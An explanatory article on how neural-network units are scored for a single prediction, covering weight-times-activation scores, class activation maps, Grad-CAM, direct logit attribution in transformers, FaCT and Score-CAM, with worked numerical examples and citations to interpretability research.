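# How internal units are scored, displayed and checked for a single neural-network prediction

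## Units, relevance scores and what it means to drive a prediction

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer using weights learned in training. A large network can produce millions of these intermediate numbers for one input, and usually only some of them matter much to the output. Unit attribution means estimating how much each number contributed to a particular output, so that a person can look at the largest contributors and get some idea of how the network produced it. Researchers first did this with image classifiers, though most of the work now concerns language models.

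### Units and activations

A unit is a part of the network with its own activation, the value it takes on a given input. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a broad definition, under which anything that turns the network's input into a single number can count. The simplest unit is a neuron, one entry in a layer. In a convolutional network, the kind of image classifier on which these methods began, the usual unit is a channel, which applies the same small pattern detector at every position of the image. This produces a grid of values, called an activation map, with high values where the pattern occurs. Some papers, such as *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023), also call channels neurons. Language-model researchers often prefer sparse-autoencoder (SAE) features, units that a second, separately trained model extracts from a layer's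 activations.

The network's final layer produces logits, which are raw scores for each class or, in a language model, for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A standard formula, the softmax, converts them to probabilities. The target is the output number that someone wants to explain. A unit's relevance score is the number that a method gives the unit for its part in producing the target on one input.

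### Response, activity and effect

What a unit responds to across many inputs, how strongly it is active on the current input, and how much it affected the current output are three different things that are easily confused. For example, suppose a classifier sorts photographs of pets into dogs and cats. Its training photographs showed both animals on lawns equally often, so its later layers never learned to use grass, although an earlier layer has a unit that detects it. On a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the grass unit has an activation of 9, the highest in its layer, while a unit for floppy ears has an activation of only 2. Setting the grass unit to zero and rerunning the remaining layers leaves both class scores unchanged, but doing the same to the ear unit lowers the dog score. Ranking the units by activation would put grass at the top of an explanation for "dog", even though the grass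 unit affected neither score.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave features of Google's Gemma 2 language models two scores. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that rank highest when its direction is projected onto the vocabulary. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature on a neutral prompt raises the model's probability for the list's top-ranked token. A feature in layer 8 that activates on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of about 0.000005. Another, in layer 22, promoted the word "hair" and had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Features rarely scored high on both. Those in the first half of the network mostly tracked the input, and those in the last third mostly affected the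 output. The output score shows what a feature can do when amplified on a neutral prompt, which may differ from what it did on some other input.

A unit's activation strength gives some indication of its effect on a prediction, but two equally active units can differ a good deal in effect. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared features that respond to a single token with other features of similar activation at the same positions. Across 2,626 such pairs in Gemma-2-2B, removing the single-token features damaged the target logit more, even among the most weakly active quarter, and the gap widened as activation grew. Selectivity is a poor guide, at least over a whole dataset. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) cites an older finding by Morcos and colleagues that how strongly a unit prefers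 one class does not predict its contribution to generalization.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) defines causal importance for pieces of a network's weights, and the definition also works well for saying what it means for a unit to drive a prediction. A component is causally important on a particular input if the model needs it to compute its output on that input, and unimportant to the extent that one can ablate it, wholly or partly, without changing that output. Importance is therefore a matter of degree and is defined separately for each input. The definition doesn't specify what counts as the output or how to ablate a component, and these choices can change the ranking.

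### Choices that come before the score

The analyst first picks a layer and a kind of unit, which determine the concepts the explanation can use. Early layers of an image classifier mostly represent colours and textures, and later layers mostly represent parts and whole objects. The number of units also varies. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a classic image classifier, has 256 channels, while the feed-forward blocks of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, have 239,616 neurons in total. In a language model, each neuron also takes a separate value at every token, so the analyst must decide whether to score it once for the whole input or once per token.

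Next comes the target. Give the pet classifier a third class, goldfish, and suppose that grass now adds 3 points to the logits of both dog and cat and nothing to goldfish. On the lawn photograph the logits are 8 for dog, 5 for cat and 0 for goldfish. Removing the grass unit has these effects:

| Target | With grass unit | Without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog logit | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Dog logit minus cat logit | 3 | 3 | 0 |
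| Dog logit minus goldfish logit | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Probability of dog | 95.2% | 94.6% | 0.6 points |

All four rows are correct explanations of different things: why the dog score is high, why dog scored higher than cat, why dog scored higher than goldfish, and why the classifier's confidence was so high.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that swap activations between inputs, lists the weaknesses of each target. The difference between two logits misses any unit that raises both, and it can grow because the wrong answer's logit fell. Log-probability hardly rises once the correct answer is the top guess. Probability can jump suddenly after a modest change in logits. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) points out that probability can also hide units that push an answer down, because an average answer and a suppressed one both end up near zero. However, probability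 allows comparison between models whose logits have different scales.

These differences showed up in an experiment on GPT-2 XL, by now an old model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) measured where in a sentence the model's feed-forward blocks mattered for recalling a fact. The researchers corrupted the input with noise. With probability as the target, the last token of the subject had 1.74 times the effect of the middle tokens. The ratio fell to 0.77 with logit difference, so the choice of target changed which position appeared to matter more.

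For a language model, the analyst must also choose which logits to explain, because the model produces logits for its entire vocabulary at every position. After "The parents", the analyst might explain the logit of "are", or the contrast between "are" and "is", which isolates the choice of plural over singular. The contrast between "are" and "were" would isolate tense. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the singular–plural contrast for grammar, and the sum of the five highest logits for questions with no obvious rival answer.

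Every contribution is also measured against a baseline, the value that stands for the unit's absence. Zero is the simplest choice, though it may put later layers in a state that never occurred in training. The alternatives are the unit's average over a dataset or its value on a contrasting input, such as "The parent" in place of "The parents". Arora and colleagues used zero or the value on the contrasting input when scoring units, and in their main tests they removed units by setting them to their average.

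Comparing against a contrasting input answers the most precise question, but also the narrowest. In experiments on SAE features, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that only features whose activation differs between the two inputs receive a score, which leaves about 10,700 to 31,100 scored features per example. A unit that detects family members would be equally active on "parent" and "parents" and would score zero, however much the model needs it to make sense of the sentence.

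Finally, explanations differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one input, while a global one concerns a whole class or the whole model. TCAV, a global method that Lee and colleagues describe in their survey, estimates how often, across images of a class, a small push in the direction of a concept raises the class score. It might show that stripes generally count towards "zebra", but that would not explain why the classifier answered "zebra" for one photograph in which tall grass hides most of the stripes. Generalizing from one image to the class is just as unsafe, because a unit that drove one prediction may contribute nothing to the rest.

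### Which units can a person read?

An accurate relevance score for a unit is useful only if the reader can interpret the unit, and many units respond to several unrelated things. These units are usually called polysemantic, and units that respond to one coherent thing are called monosemantic. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses these terms as working descriptions rather than formal definitions, because nobody can directly observe the underlying features of a real model. The standard explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a unit that fires on mentions of Socrates and on mentions of Los Angeles. Even if this unit's high relevance score is accurate, the reader can't tell which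 of the two it responded to unless the input makes that clear.

An early experiment suggested that single units are still special. In *Network Dissection: Quantifying Interpretability of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) counted how many distinct visual concepts had a matching channel in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. They then rotated the layer's axes at random, so that each new unit was a mixture of all 256 old ones. The rotation loses no information, because later layers can undo it and compute exactly the same answers: *g*(*Q*ᵀ*Qf*(*x*)) = *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *f*(*x*) is the layer's output, *Q* is the rotation and *g* is the rest of the network.

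The count fell by 80 percent, but it should have stayed about the same if interpretable directions were common throughout the space. In a companion test, the researchers retrained the upper layers of a similar network, which reached 51.9 percent accuracy on the original axes and 51.7 percent on rotated ones. Two networks can therefore classify about equally well even if only one has units that a person can interpret, and their accuracy can't be used to tell which one it is.

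Neurons are still polysemantic often enough to be a nuisance, and SAEs are meant to fix that. An SAE rewrites a layer's activation vector **x** as a sum of learned directions:

**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + *f*ₘ**d**ₘ

Here **b** is a constant, each **d** is a direction and each *f* is the activation of one feature. The SAE has far more features than the layer has neurons, often tens of thousands, but it is trained to rebuild **x** with only a few active at a time. This is meant to make each direction capture one concept.

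Early comparisons favoured features over neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, found 100 random features significantly more interpretable on average than 100 random neurons. Recent results are less clear. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with one part frozen at, or held close to, random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on an automated interpretability test, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well at editing the model's behaviour. On artificial data with 3,200 known features of uneven frequency, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features while accounting for about 71 percent of the variance.

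By contrast, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that scores based on human-labelled image concepts clearly separate trained SAEs from an untrained one and from random activations. This is an easier test than Korznikov's, because Korznikov's partly frozen SAEs could still learn. Together, the results are stronger evidence against the popular metrics than against SAEs themselves. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adds to the doubt about metrics. In image models, standard measures of SAE interpretability mostly failed to agree with each other, and SAEs that rebuilt activations well still had features that were hard to describe.

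In a display of top-scoring units, prominent features matter more than the average one. Zhang and Wang tested more than 600 SAEs by giving a language model a description of a feature and asking it to rank three examples by activation. The model got the order right 61.8 percent of the time for the quarter of features that account for most activation, and 64.1 percent for the others. Guessing would give about 17 percent. The difference is small, and two of the seven SAE designs showed no significant gap. The prominent features were also more often near-duplicates of each other. In one case, a feature active on "the" and another active on possessives had nearly the same effect on the output. A ranking would list them as two contributors, and splitting one effect between them could lower both in the ranking.

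Some researchers have gone back to using neurons as units. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons measured neurons in the wrong place, at the output of a feed-forward block. Inside the block, the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes the individual axes meaningful in a way that rotated axes would not be. When they measured neurons there, about 200 accounted almost fully for how Llama 3.1 8B matched verbs to subjects, roughly as few units as with SAE features. Using neurons also avoids an SAE's reconstruction error, the part of **x** that its features miss. But they concede that a reasonably complete set is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

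*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measures the trade-off between neurons and SAE features. Neurons preserve all the information but are hard to tell apart by the paper's mathematical definition, while features from existing SAEs are easier to tell apart but lose information. A newer SAE design, whose features can take negative as well as positive values, did best on both measures in all eight combinations of model and dataset. Being distinguishable is necessary but not sufficient for a unit to have one clear meaning, though the two were correlated. For now, it seems sensible to treat the choice between neurons and features as open and to state which was used.

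### Faithful and plausible explanations

Readable units also carry a risk, because a readable explanation is easy to believe. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. People often confuse the two. The paper illustrates the harm with a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that is persuasive but wrong about the model.

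They therefore argue that human approval cannot be evidence of faithfulness, because people who could already judge whether an explanation matches the model would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model, but the highlighting would still be a false account of what the model did.

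Jacovi and Goldberg also wanted faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this view and adds that a check is useful only if the explanation could fail it. Accounts differ somewhat on what an explanation has to match. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where explanation and model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where they also go through the same internal steps. A ranked list of units implies only that these units affected this target more than the others did, relative to this baseline, which is a weaker claim than either kind of faithfulness. Formal tests of a ranking mostly examine this weaker claim.

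In practice, the analyst first chooses the units, layer, target and baseline, preferably before seeing any results, since it is tempting to keep whichever target gives the tidiest picture. A scoring method then ranks the units. The top ones need names or example inputs, because a reader can't interpret a label like "channel 138", and a display has to arrange the names and scores so that the reader can understand them. Finally, the analyst checks the results against the model and against what users actually learn. If either check fails, the analyst often has to reconsider the choice of units.

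## Multiplying each activation by its weight

The simplest way to score a unit is to multiply its activation by the weight that connects it to the target. This score is exact when the target is a weighted sum of activations, as in the last layer of many classifiers:

*s* = Σ *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here *x*ₙ is the activation of unit *n* on the current input, *w*ₙ is the unit's weight for the class in question, and the product *w*ₙ*x*ₙ is its contribution. Setting the unit to zero lowers *s* by exactly *w*ₙ*x*ₙ, regardless of the other units' activations. If the baseline *b*ₙ is not zero, the contribution becomes *w*ₙ(*x*ₙ − *b*ₙ). Many such layers also add a constant, the bias, which is not part of any unit's contribution.

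In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) compare this multiplication to a regression with two variables, *y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. The weights explain the regression globally, while the products *w*₁*x*₁ and *w*₂*x*₂ explain it locally, for a single input.

### Ranking units for one photograph

In a longer version of their Network Dissection study, Zhou and colleagues used these products to explain how a classifier recognised what people in photographs were doing. They started from ResNet-152, a convolutional network trained to recognise places, and summed each activation map in its last convolutional layer to get one number per channel. They then trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on these numbers to recognise the 40 human actions in a dataset. A linear SVM is a classifier whose score for each class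 is a weighted sum of its inputs.

For each photograph, they took the class with the highest score, multiplied every channel's number by its SVM weight for that class, and ranked the channels by the result. To show where a top-ranked channel had responded, they enlarged its activation map to the size of the photograph and kept only the top 0.2 of its activations. They had already named each channel by comparing its activation maps with labelled images.

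For a photograph that the SVM classified as gardening, the top units were detectors for person, arm, plate and potted plant. For one classified as fishing, they were person, tree, river and water. The method also helped explain some mistakes. For example, when the SVM labelled a gardening photograph "cutting vegetables", the second-ranked unit was a table detector that had responded to the ground.

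These examples are only illustrative, because the researchers showed a handful of photographs and didn't count how often the top units made sense or remove any to see whether the answer changed. The table unit plausibly caused the "cutting vegetables" mistake, but they would have had to rerun the SVM without it to find out. "Plate" is an unexpected label in a garden, and the display can't show whether the unit is misnamed or the SVM was relying on something strange. The highlighted regions are also a poor guide to how strongly a unit is active, because the cut-off is set for each image separately and even a weakly active unit gets a region.

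The scores also explain the SVM's output rather than ResNet-152's. The network had learned to classify places and had no output for gardening as an activity. A channel that matters a lot to the SVM's output might matter much less to the network's.

### A worked example

Suppose that a classifier has just four units and that its two best-scoring classes for a photograph are gardening and cutting vegetables:

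| Unit | Activation | Gardening weight | Contribution to gardening | Cutting-vegetables weight | Contribution to cutting vegetables | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2.0 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Plant | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Table | 3.0 | −0.4 | −1.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −1.5 |
| Arm | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 2.5 | | 2.4 | 0.1 |

The table unit is the most active, but it lowers the gardening logit. The arm unit has the largest weight but contributes only 1.0 because it is barely active. The plant unit contributes the most. A display of only the positive contributors would leave out the table unit, even though it affects the gardening logit more than the arm or person unit does.

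The ranking changes if the question is why gardening beat cutting vegetables. Person contributes 0.9 to both classes, so it adds nothing to the difference, and arm, which ranked second, adds almost nothing. Plant and table make equal and opposite contributions, and gardening wins by only 0.1. Zhou and colleagues ranked units only by their contribution to the winning class, so their display for the misclassified gardening photograph explains why "cutting vegetables" scored high but may not explain why it scored higher than "gardening".

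A unit's contribution also depends on the baseline. If the table unit's average activation across the dataset were 3.0, the same as its activation for this photograph, its contribution relative to that average would be zero.

### Class activation maps

The same weights can show where in an image the evidence for a class lies. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM) for networks that end by pooling each activation map into one number and feeding these numbers to a single linear layer. If *f*ₖ(*x*, *y*) is the activation of channel *k* at position (*x*, *y*), the class score is

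*S* = Σₖ *w*ₖ Σₓ,ᵧ *f*ₖ(*x*, *y*) = Σₓ,ᵧ Σₖ *w*ₖ *f*ₖ(*x*, *y*)

The two sides add up the same numbers in a different order. Adding over positions first gives each channel's contribution, which is the ranking described above. Adding over channels first gives each position's contribution, which is the class activation map:

*M*(*x*, *y*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ *f*ₖ(*x*, *y*)

Enlarging this map and laying it over the image produces a heat map. The heat map shows where the evidence is but not which units it came from, and the contributions of different units can cancel out. In the example above, a spot where the plant unit has an activation of 0.5 and the table unit has 1.5 would get 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and look irrelevant, although both units responded there.

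The researchers also ranked units for whole classes by weight alone. Detectors for dog faces and body fur ranked as important for the Lakeland terrier class, as did detectors for sofas, tables and fireplaces for the living room class. This ranking is global, so it doesn't explain the prediction for any one photograph.

CAM only works on networks with particular final layers. Using it on popular classifiers of the time required replacing those layers and retraining, which in most cases lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. AlexNet's error rose more, from 42.6 to 51.1 percent.

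### Replacing weights with gradients

Grad-CAM removes the need to retrain. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the weight with a gradient, the rate at which the class score changes when an activation increases slightly. A channel has one gradient for each position in its map, and Grad-CAM averages them into a single weight:

αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢ,ⱼ ∂*s*/∂*A*ᵢⱼₖ

where *Z* is the number of positions and *A*ᵢⱼₖ is the activation of channel *k* at position (*i*, *j*). The heat map is then the weighted sum Σₖ αₖ*A*ₖ, with negative values set to zero.

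On a network whose final layers have the form CAM requires, this gives the same map as CAM up to a constant factor, because the gradient of a weighted sum with respect to each input is that input's weight. On other networks it is an approximation, which Selvaraju and colleagues call a "partial linearization" of the layers that follow.

Setting negative values to zero makes the map better at locating objects. Without this step, the error in one localization test rose from 59.65 to 74.98 percent. But the step also hides evidence against the class, and a map can locate an object well without accurately showing what the network used. To check faithfulness, the researchers covered patches of 2,510 images and compared the resulting changes in class score with the maps. The rank correlation was weak for both methods, though higher for Grad-CAM (0.254) than for CAM (0.208).

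Averaging the gradients causes a more basic problem when positions have different weights, as they do if the pooled layer is missing. Suppose a channel has activations of 2 and 4 at two positions, and their weights for the class score are 3 and −1. The true contributions are 6 and −4, for a total of 2. Grad-CAM averages the weights to 1 and gets contributions of 2 and 4, for a total of 6. It highlights the second position more strongly even though that position lowered the class score, and it triples the channel's apparent contribution.

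Draelos and Carin proposed HiResCAM to fix this by multiplying each activation by its own gradient before adding up the channels. For networks that end in a single linear layer, they prove that the map consists of exactly the terms that make up the class score, apart from the bias. The guarantee holds only at the last convolutional layer.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, showed how misleading a single weight per map can be. They trained a version of the image classifier VGG16 with some connections permanently set to zero, so that the bottom 24 percent of the image could not affect the output. The correct class was still among the network's top five guesses 87 percent of the time. CAM methods nevertheless highlighted objects in that part of the image. Most of the variants they discuss, with the exception of HiResCAM, use one weight per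 map. These include Score-CAM, which gets its weights by masking the input instead of from gradients.

### When more layers follow

Giving each position its own gradient does not solve everything. If several layers separate the unit from the target, the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, which may be very different from the effect of removing the unit. Two small cases show how the score can fail in either direction:

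- A later unit computes min(1, *x*), and *x* is 3. A slight increase in *x* changes nothing, so the gradient is zero and so is the score. But setting *x* to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.
- A later unit computes max(0, *x* − 2), and *x* is again 3. The gradient is 1, so the score is 3. But the output is only 1, and removing *x* can't lower it by more than that.

In the second case, the missing −2 comes from the bias, which the score ignores. The maps also get worse farther from the output. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's localization deteriorated progressively at earlier layers, though this is partly because units there respond to small local patterns rather than whole objects.

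### Direct effects in a language model

The weighted sum applies again in transformers, the networks behind current language models. Each component, such as an attention head or a feed-forward block, adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. At the end, the model multiplies this total by an unembedding matrix, which holds a vector of weights **u** for every token in the vocabulary. If we ignore normalization, as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) does when it writes out the sum, a token's logit is therefore the sum of every component's output multiplied by that token's **u**. Reading off one component's term is called direct logit attribution. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents it as a companion to the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the whole residual stream partway through the model.

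*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) extends the split to single neurons. A neuron with activation *x*ₙ adds *x*ₙ**v**ₙ to the residual stream, where **v**ₙ is its output vector, so its direct contribution to the logit is *x*ₙ(**v**ₙ · **u**). This is the same product *w*ₙ*x*ₙ, with **v**ₙ · **u** as the weight. To explain why one token received a higher logit than another, the analyst replaces **u** with the first token's **u** minus the second's.

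Researchers often use the method to decide which parts of a model to examine. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studied 50 small models trained to tell apart two types of elliptic curve. The feed-forward block in layer 1 had on average 3.2 times the direct contribution of the one in layer 0 and 7.5 times that of a single attention head, so the researchers then examined its neurons. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), researchers used the method on a puzzle about placing digits in a grid and found attention heads that lower the logit of digits already present in a column. When they removed such heads, the suppression disappeared, which is stronger evidence than the attribution alone.

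Normalization makes the sum approximate. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall spread, which depends on every component. Direct logit attribution treats this divisor as fixed, but removing a component would change it. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting error for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 passages of text. They compared each head's attribution with the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream. The two differed on average by 49 percent of the size of the true direct effect. They then retrained the model to work without normalization, which made it slightly less accurate but reduced the error to zero.

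Even an exact direct effect leaves out everything a component does through later layers. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in a four-layer model. One attention head in the first layer writes a signal to the residual stream, and six of the eight heads in the third layer remove most of that signal. The total still includes the signal as one positive term and several negative ones, so the first head seems to contribute to the logits even though its signal is mostly gone. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61 percent of its apparent contribution.

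The researchers then wrote prompts on which the head appeared to matter. In one, about something in a cupboard, the head seemed to favour "bottom" over "top" as the next word. Replacing the head's input with unrelated text left this apparent contribution almost unchanged, so the head could not have been using the prompt to choose the word. The same replacement strongly affected four other heads with high scores. The example comes from a single head in a small model, and it is unclear how common such erasure is in large models. The researchers recommend testing varied prompts and checking the attribution with experiments that swap activations.

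### Building a network whose contributions add up

Another option is to design the network so that it keeps the form of a weighted sum all the way through. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, did this for image classifiers by combining two parts. The first is a type of layer known as B-cos, which has no bias and scales each unit's weighted sum by how closely the input's direction matches the unit's weights. Such a layer computes

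*f*(**x**) = **W**(**x**)**x**

where the weights **W**(**x**) depend on the input. For any one input they are just a table of numbers, and multiplying the tables of successive layers gives a single table that leads from any layer to the output.

The second part is a sparse autoencoder, also without biases, inserted into the network itself. Its features, which the paper calls concepts, are the only information that later layers receive. Because the SAE's reconstruction error never reaches those layers, no part of the logit is left unexplained. If *U*ᵢⱼₖ is the activation of concept *k* at position (*i*, *j*), the logit for a class is

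*L* = Σₖ Σᵢ,ⱼ *W*ᵢⱼₖ(**U**) *U*ᵢⱼₖ = Σₖ Contributionₖ

The concepts can come from any layer. In one photograph of a school bus, an early-layer concept for the colour yellow contributed 4.3 percent of the "school bus" logit. The same calculation works between layers. For example, a concept for curves contributed 2.9 percent of the activation of a later-layer concept for wheels.

Adding the SAE lowered the B-cos networks' accuracy by less than 3 percentage points on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Participants in a small user study found the concepts easier to interpret than the networks' original channels. But the method explains only networks built in this way, so someone who wants to explain an ordinary classifier already in use would have to replace it first.

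FaCT uses one set of concepts for all classes, so it can compare the evidence for two classes. When a network misclassified basketball as volleyball, concepts for balls, jerseys, people in sports shirts and limbs contributed to both logits, while others contributed to only one. As with the person unit in the worked example, the shared concepts help explain the error only to the extent that they contributed more to the volleyball logit than to the basketball logit.

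Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared FaCT's contributions with two approximate measures of importance, saliency and Sobol indices. Saliency uses gradients. Sobol indices are calculated by switching many random combinations of concepts on and off and estimating how much of the variation in the output each concept accounts for. The researchers deleted concepts from most to least important, as ranked by each of the three measures, and tracked the top logit and the accuracy. Both should fall quickly if the measure is good. On 400 images from 50 classes, deleting concepts in the order given by FaCT's contributions produced the steepest falls in two types of network, especially at earlier layers.

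Some of that advantage came from a few concepts that were active on every image. The researchers suspect that these concepts encode the average of the layer's activations, in which case deleting them would damage any prediction. When they protected these concepts from deletion, the sudden early collapse disappeared, but FaCT's ranking still did best. The test was somewhat unfair to Sobol indices because the researchers used only 4 sampling designs, compared with 32 in an earlier method. Even this sparse version needed over 32,000 runs of the network per image, because there were 8,192 or more concepts. A method that multiplies gradients by activations would have been a closer comparison, but neither rival does this.

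The deletion test is necessary because contributions can add up to the logit without being correct. For example, equal shares of the logit for every concept would add up to it, but they wouldn't explain the prediction. FaCT's contributions are better than equal shares because they come from the weights the network applied to this input. But those weights depend on which concepts are active, so removing one concept changes the weights of the others.

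In an ordinary linear layer, a unit's contribution equals the effect of removing it. In FaCT the two can differ, as an example with a single B-cos unit shows. Suppose the unit has weights 0.6 and 0.8 and inputs 3 and 4. The inputs contribute 1.8 and 3.2, so the weighted sum is 5. Because the inputs point in the same direction as the weights, the scaling factor is 1 and the output is also 5. Setting the second input to zero reduces the weighted sum to 1.8, but it also worsens the match in direction, which lowers the scaling factor to 0.6 and the output to 1.08. The output therefore falls by 3.92, more than the 3.2 that the second input contributed. Removing only the first input lowers the output by 2.44 rather than 1.8, and the two losses add up to 6.36, more than the whole output. The contributions in FaCT therefore show how the network computed a logit, but finding what the logit would have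 been without a concept requires removing that concept and running the network again.

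## Scoring an activation map by masking the input with it

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, so it can be a very poor estimate of the effect of a large one. Score-CAM, which Haofan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020, runs the network on altered copies of the image instead of using gradients. For each channel, it hides the parts of the image where the channel was inactive and uses the class score for what is left to set the channel's weight. It then adds up the weighted activation maps to make a heat map, as CAM and Grad-CAM do.

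### The procedure

1. Run the network on the image *X* and record the activation map *A*ₖ of every channel *k* in one layer, usually the last convolutional layer.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the image, giving *U*ₖ, and rescale it to run from 0 to 1: *M*ₖ = (*U*ₖ − min *U*ₖ) / (max *U*ₖ − min *U*ₖ)
3. Multiply the image by this mask pixel by pixel, run the network on the result, and subtract the target's value for a baseline image *X*₀: Δₖ = *s*(*X* ⊙ *M*ₖ) − *s*(*X*₀)
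4. Turn these changes into weights that add up to 1, using a softmax across the channels: *w*ₖ = exp(Δₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Δⱼ)
5. Add up the weighted maps and set any negative values to zero, an operation known as ReLU: *L* = ReLU(Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ)

Here *s* is the target, usually the logit or probability of a class, and the baseline is often a black image. For a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, the last layer's maps may be only 7 by 7, so an enlarged mask looks like a few soft blobs and rarely follows an object's outline.

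The third step is slow because it runs the network once per channel. The last convolutional layer has 512 channels in VGG16 and 2,048 in ResNet-50, another common classifier. Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, estimates that methods of this kind are typically hundreds of times slower than gradient-based ones, while *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) measured Score-CAM as roughly eight times slower. Part of the difference between these estimates may come from running many masked images at once, which a graphics processor does efficiently.

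### What the softmax does to the weights

Suppose that a layer has three channels and that masking the image with their maps changes the class score by 2, 1 and −1:

| Channel | Score change | Exponential of the change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.39 | 0.71 |
| B | 1 | 2.72 | 0.26 |
| C | −1 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

Channel C's region lowered the score, but C still gets a small positive weight, so its map brightens the heat map. At a position where C's activation is 50 and A's is 1, C adds more than twice as much as A. This may be one reason Score-CAM can emphasise strongly activated regions that are irrelevant to the class, a weakness that *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) mentions.

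*Beyond Softmax* (2025) argues that the sign of a channel's weight should show whether the channel counts for or against the class. The paper criticises the softmax across classes, but Score-CAM's softmax across channels breaks the same rule by making every weight positive, so Score-CAM can't show evidence against a class. The positive weights also make the final ReLU redundant in most classifiers. As Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out, activation maps that have already passed through a ReLU contain no negative values, so a sum of them with positive weights can't be negative either.

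The baseline image has no effect on the weights, because subtracting the same number from every change doesn't alter the softmax. Changes of −5, −6 and −8 would give exactly the weights in the table, so a reader who sees only the weights can't tell whether any region raised the score. TorchCAM subtracts the score of the original image, while the *score cam* module of the pytorch-grad-cam library subtracts nothing, but this difference has no consequence.

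The scale of the target matters much more. If the changes were ten times as large, at 20, 10 and −10, channel A would get 99.995 percent of the weight and the heat map would be little more than A's map. If the target were a probability, no two changes could differ by more than 1, so no channel could have more than about 2.7 times the weight of another. With 512 channels, the heat map would be close to a plain average of all the maps. The InterpretDL library skips the softmax and uses the masked image's class probability as the weight, so a probability of 0.9 counts 90 times as much as one of 0.01. Two heat maps of the same photograph can therefore look different even though both are called Score-CAM.

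### The case against gradients

The Score-CAM paper gives two objections to using gradients. First, gradients can be noisy, or can vanish when a later unit is saturated and no longer reacts to small changes. Second, a channel with a higher Grad-CAM weight can contribute less to the class score than a channel with a lower one, a problem the paper calls "false confidence". In the paper's example, masking an image with the map of the highest-weighted channel raised the score less than masking it with the map of a lower-weighted channel.

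This example is convincing only if masking the image is the right way to measure a channel's contribution. Grad-CAM's weight estimates how the output would change if the channel's activation changed inside the network, while the masking test shows what the network recognises in one part of the image. The two can therefore give different results and both be correct.

The developers also compared the finished heat maps, using two measures from earlier work. Both mask the image with the whole heat map and check how the probability of the class changes. If *Y*ᵢ is the probability for the full image *i* and *O*ᵢ is the probability for the masked one, then over *N* images

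average drop = (100/*N*) Σᵢ max(0, *Y*ᵢ − *O*ᵢ) / *Y*ᵢ

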